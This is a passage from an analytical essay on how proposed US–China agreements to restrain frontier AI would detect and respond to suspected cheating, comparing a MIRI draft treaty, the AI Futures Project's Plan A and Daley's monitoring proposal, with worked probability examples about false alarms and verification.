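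Monitoring may also get harder as AI improves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance beyond today's frontier without large data centres. Violations of a pause could therefore become smaller and harder to see just as the time to respond was shrinking. Daley writes that detection "provides information, not a warning" if it comes after developers have trained and copied a banned system.

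### Sharing technology in return for restraint

An agreement might survive poor monitoring if cheaters risked losing something valuable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. In the model, two states can fund AI research each period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may be decisive and end the race.

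Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets useful technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents.

The size of the gap can decide whether this works. In one example, both states accept the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader won't keep sharing because it has too little to fear. Paying the laggard money instead can also fail, because the gap grows as the leader continues its research, until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying.

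Stafford and Trager then considered a case in which the laggard can do research in secret and only an accident exposes it. The bargain can still hold if the decisive discovery is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or damaging enough to make secret research unattractive. These results were computed for particular parameter values, and they are less reassuring about a race that both sides think is nearly over.

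When the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can instead agree on a transfer at fixed intervals. This makes false alarms possible, because a leader that has made no recent discoveries may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. Suppose the leader starts two discoveries ahead, has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period and owes a transfer every three periods. It has a 1% chance of making no discoveries in the first nine periods and missing the third transfer, which ends the deal although neither side has cheated. With transfers every five periods, the chance of missing the third falls to about 0.05%, but the laggard gets less technology in return for its restraint.

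## How proposed AI agreements would answer suspected cheating

As of August 2026, the United States and China had no agreement to restrain frontier AI, and Daley still treated even a limited monitoring deal as hypothetical. Several groups have drafted such agreements. Their plans rely on similar monitoring but differ in what would happen after an ambiguous signal, the point at which a false alarm either gets resolved or starts to do damage.

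### The draft treaty's deadlines

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed procedure. It is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The table shows how members would deal with a suspected violation.

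| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A member tells the suspect and the agency about its concern | None | Any member |
| The suspect acknowledges the notice | 36 hours | |
| The suspect provides clarification | 5 days | |
| Inspectors visit a suspected site (a "challenge inspection") | Access within 24 hours of the agency's call | A majority of the agency's Executive Council |
| More monitoring, surrender of AI chips, or sanctions | None | The Council, if it finds a violation |
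| Sabotage, seizure or military attack ("protective actions") | None | Any member with "credible evidence" |

A false alarm at a declared data centre is most likely to end at the clarification step. The operator has records of what the chips were doing, and the agency can check them against its own cameras and power meters or rerun some of the work at its own facility, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the suspect's word. Undeclared sites have no such records, so the challenge inspection is the main safeguard there.

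The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the Council votes for more, so inspections could not replace clarification. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centres, and each has a 5% chance a month of producing an odd reading for innocent reasons. The country would average 60 false alarms a year. If clarification settles 95% of them, only three need an inspection.

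On the website, the Council has 15 seats, and no country has a veto over inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a longer MIRI proposal, starts with a council of only the United States and China. If such a council decided by majority vote, the accused country could block any inspection.

Members can spend a week asking questions before they act because crossing the computing limit is still a long way from building a superintelligence. An H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would pass the limit in seven hours. In six days, roughly the time allowed for clarification and access, they would reach 20 times the limit. That is only about five times the computing that Scher and colleagues estimate went into DeepSeek-R1, a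 Chinese model from 2025. Better algorithms will narrow the gap between the limit and a superintelligence, much as growing computing power shortens the response window in Gan's model.

### The emergency exception

Members are supposed to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force, but this applies only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that thought its rival was days away from superintelligence would surely call that an emergency. It could then skip both clarification and inspection, the steps most likely to show that it was wrong.

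The party taking action would also judge the evidence by itself. It would have to explain its action publicly, but could wait until security permitted. The Council would review the action only afterwards. The draft therefore allows its most destructive response to be based on a private signal.

Members also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action. The promise could prevent a retaliation spiral if the target had cheated, but it would probably fail after a false alarm, as contrition would. If the Council later found the attack unnecessary, it could penalise the attacker, but the draft's penalties do not include compensation for the victim.

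Another clause requires the agency to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes it harder to treat a violation as an accident and stops a cheat from using good intentions as an excuse, but it also puts a careless university laboratory in the same category as a secret military programme.

### Plan A leaves the answer to bargaining

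The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, has far fewer rules. It describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A relies on openness to expose cheating early. Companies would publish their AI research, and logs from research data centres would appear online in real time. In a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo compares this with monthly visits by government auditors, which would leave a company free to cheat between visits. Public logs would let rival firms and foreign governments notice a dangerous experiment almost at once.

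Their next step is less clear. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two "bargain and threaten" until both countries ban it. The critic objects that an agreement should leave less room for such threats, and that governments will hesitate to sign one without knowing how it settles disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that even this loose arrangement would be much better than none.

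If bargaining fails, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. Plan A includes this option because computing power would keep growing during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the increase at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A race that resumed with all those chips would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. To make destruction less likely to start a war, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in Canada. The chips could also have kill switches controlled by the rival.

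Kokotajlo expects a government that destroyed its rival's data centres to lose its own in return, so it would do so only in a dire situation. This arrangement resembles grim trigger more than any of the milder rules. Both sides would suffer, whoever cheated, and neither could undo the damage after a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that such exposed data centres could invite pre-emption or rapid destruction during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence benefits from radars that can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

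The kill switches could allow a gentler response. In one version, a chip stops working unless it keeps receiving a code from the rival country. If the chip started working again when the codes resumed, the rival government could shut down a suspect site for a week while it investigated. Kokotajlo presents the switches only as a last resort.

Friedman reports that the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, cites the project's supplement on the subject and gives "about a 50% chance" of breakdown or significant degradation. Either figure implies a risk of 6% to 7% a year if the risk stays constant. Both estimates cover breakdown from any cause, and Kokotajlo mentions a war over Taiwan as one possibility. If false alarms had even a 1% chance of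 ending the deal each year, they would have a nearly 10% chance of ending it within ten years.

### An unexplained rise in power use

Suppose a declared data centre in China normally draws 60 megawatts, then its consumption rises to 90 and stays there. The operator may have started a banned training run, but new customers, a cooling problem or a faulty meter could produce the same reading. If American analysts initially put the chance of a banned run at 2%, and such a rise is ten times as likely during a banned run as otherwise, their estimate increases to about 17%.

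Under the draft treaty, the agency would see the reading on its own meter, so the alarm would be a public signal once the agency told both governments. If its other checks could not rule out a banned run, the agency could order the operator to switch off the chips. If the United States notified China at noon on Tuesday, China would have to acknowledge the notice by midnight on Wednesday and explain the rise by noon on Sunday.

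The operator blames new customers and hands over its records, and the agency reruns a sample of the work. Suppose the results match the records at 95% of honest sites and 10% of cheating ones. If the results don't match, inspectors search the site. They find 90% of real violations and wrongly report a violation at 1% of honest sites.

| Evidence so far | Chance of a banned run |
|---|---|
| Power use rises | 17% |
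| The rerun matches the records | 2% |
| The rerun does not match | 79% |
| No match, but inspectors find nothing | 27% |
| No match, and inspectors report a violation | 99.7% |

A match returns suspicion to its original level. A mismatch is a good reason to search the site but a poor reason to attack it, since about one such case in five would be innocent. If the search finds nothing, the remaining 27% chance of cheating might justify extra meters for a few months. These figures assume that the operator cannot use the same trick to pass both the rerun and the inspection.

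Switching the chips off on Monday night could make sense even with a 17% chance of a banned run. Suppose switching them off loses 1 point in computing, destroying the site loses 50, and either would stop a banned run. Switching off is worthwhile if the run would do more than about 6 points of harm, while destroying the site would require about 300. A government that feared human extinction might put the harm far above 300, but switching the chips off would still give it the same protection with a fiftieth of the loss.

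Plan A would handle a research site faster. The site's logs are public, so specialists around the world could compare them with the power reading that same night and might trace the rise in power use to an ordinary experiment within hours. But more observers create more false alarms. If 20 groups each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an innocent rise, the chance that at least one raises the alarm is 18%. Others could correct the mistake in public, though perhaps not before politicians had reacted.

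The logs would help less if the data centre served customers, because Plan A keeps customers' activity private. The explanation would then depend on monitoring devices and on the auditors each country sends to the other's sites. The published accounts of Plan A include no deadline for an answer and no agreed penalty if those auditors disagree. The two presidents might quickly agree on a joint search. They might instead start threatening each other's data centres, and each would have to guess whether the other was bargaining or preparing to act.

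### Agreeing on the consequences beforehand

Daley proposes a more modest deal with clearer consequences for cheating. The United States and China could keep developing more capable AI, but they would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow.

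In the data-centre case, China might admit that the operator had started a large training run without declaring it. A late declaration would repair much of the damage, because the deal is meant to give warning. Under a ban, the operator would also have to stop the run and perhaps give up the resulting model.

Daley suggests extra inspections and suspending access to each other's markets as graduated consequences. Extra inspections are the better first response when monitoring is noisy, because they fall mainly on the suspect, produce more evidence and can stop at any time. Suspending market access hurts both countries, which is also the main drawback of a joint punishment. Announcing the sequence in advance would at least help an accused country recognise a penalty as part of the agreement rather than a new violation.

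None of the three proposals includes a rule for combining several weak alarms. Under the draft treaty and Daley's proposal, monitors would collect continuous records, so they could pool months of readings before calling for a penalty. Without an agreed rule, an accuser could pick out the five strange nights in a year and ignore the 360 normal ones. Daley recommends that a jointly trusted panel test the monitoring against agreed methods of cheating and publish the range of uncertainty. The parties could use the results to estimate how many odd readings to expect from a site that is following the rules.

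### Sharing evidence without helping a cheat

Like inspections, continuous monitoring can expose secrets. Daley points out that a series of power and chip-use readings could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing supply is. If governments fear this exposure, they will offer less data, which leaves more alarms unexplained and leads their rivals to demand more access.

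*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a technical way to ease the conflict. Data centres would contain simple verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would run computations without revealing their contents. For example, it could rerun the Chinese operator's work and report only whether the results matched. According to the report, such checks are possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Friedman is more doubtful, and notes that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core verification work that is behind schedule or not yet started.

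Openness can also help secret projects directly, because they can copy published methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's rough estimates for three policies.

| Policy | AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
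| Let auditors send out only a minimal signal | 7% | 0% |

Plan A favors the most open policy on the grounds that secret projects would have too few chips to exploit what they learned. In effect, it limits the size of the breaches it tolerates rather than their number. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a military project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

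Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centres could do it in months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a fair argument for some kind of agreement, but it is less reassuring once one exists, because the large projects would be holding back while the hidden one was not. *Five counterintuitive insights* still estimates a roughly 20% risk that a secret project would overtake the parties to the deal or come close enough to force them to respond.

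The draft treaty also allows small amounts of computing. Training runs below 10²² operations need no approval, and clusters of up to 16 H100s can stay outside declared sites as long as nobody links them together. But the treaty doesn't limit how many minor or ambiguous breaches a country may commit before it faces a penalty. A rival could therefore keep committing violations just small enough for the Council to excuse, as in the earlier examples of cheating within the margin of error.

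### Making it safe to admit a mistake

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft requires a country to halt and report any illegal training run it discovers within its borders. The run can resume only with the agency's approval. Each country must also set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries. These rules would turn some implementation errors into public signals before a rival detected them and suspected deliberate cheating.

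But the draft does not guarantee a lower penalty for a country that reports itself. If a government thinks there is a 60% chance that the agency will find its illegal run, and the penalty would be 10 points, then hiding the run carries an expected penalty of 6 points. The government gains by confessing only if the penalty for a reported violation is below 6. That penalty cannot be zero, or a government could train a valuable model, confess and keep the benefit. Making it delete the model would remove most of that temptation, though its researchers would still know what they had learned.

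Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the INF Treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and let the agency remove or disable its large chip clusters. Even after it left, other members could use force against it if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. These terms would prevent a government from using a false alarm as an excuse to resume the race. But they would also leave a country facing repeated false accusations with no safe way to leave, which might discourage countries from joining.

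### When officials explain away a true alarm

Officials can use clarification to correct false alarms, but they may also dismiss real violations. Kokotajlo worries that a company might persuade government auditors that it was doing harmless safety research when it was training a superintelligence. Officials may also want to believe an innocent explanation, which is nearly always available, because a confirmed violation could destroy an agreement that their government spent years negotiating. Plan A describes how its own scheme might fail, and in these scenarios the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders underestimate the danger.

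Explaining away detected violations would weaken deterrence even if the instruments were excellent. In Gan's example, a pause deters cheating only if the chance of a timely response is at least 32%. If monitors detect 45% of violations in time but officials explain away a third of those, the chance falls to 30%, and cheating becomes worthwhile.

It helps if people other than officials can raise an alarm. Under the draft treaty, any member can ask for clarification, and whistleblowers can report directly to the agency and receive asylum. Plan A goes further by publishing the research logs, so a government that dismissed an alarm would have to defend its decision against outside experts. Publishing the logs would also make it harder for a government to let a false alarm pass quietly.

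An automatic inspection after any failed clarification would be safer than an automatic penalty, which would punish honest countries whenever the instruments failed. A mistaken inspection would take some of an honest country's time and perhaps expose some of its secrets. Either measure would remove officials' discretion, so a cheat could no longer escape inspection by finding a sympathetic official. The draft treaty instead requires a Council vote before every challenge inspection, which lets diplomats stop the process just when inspectors could get better evidence.
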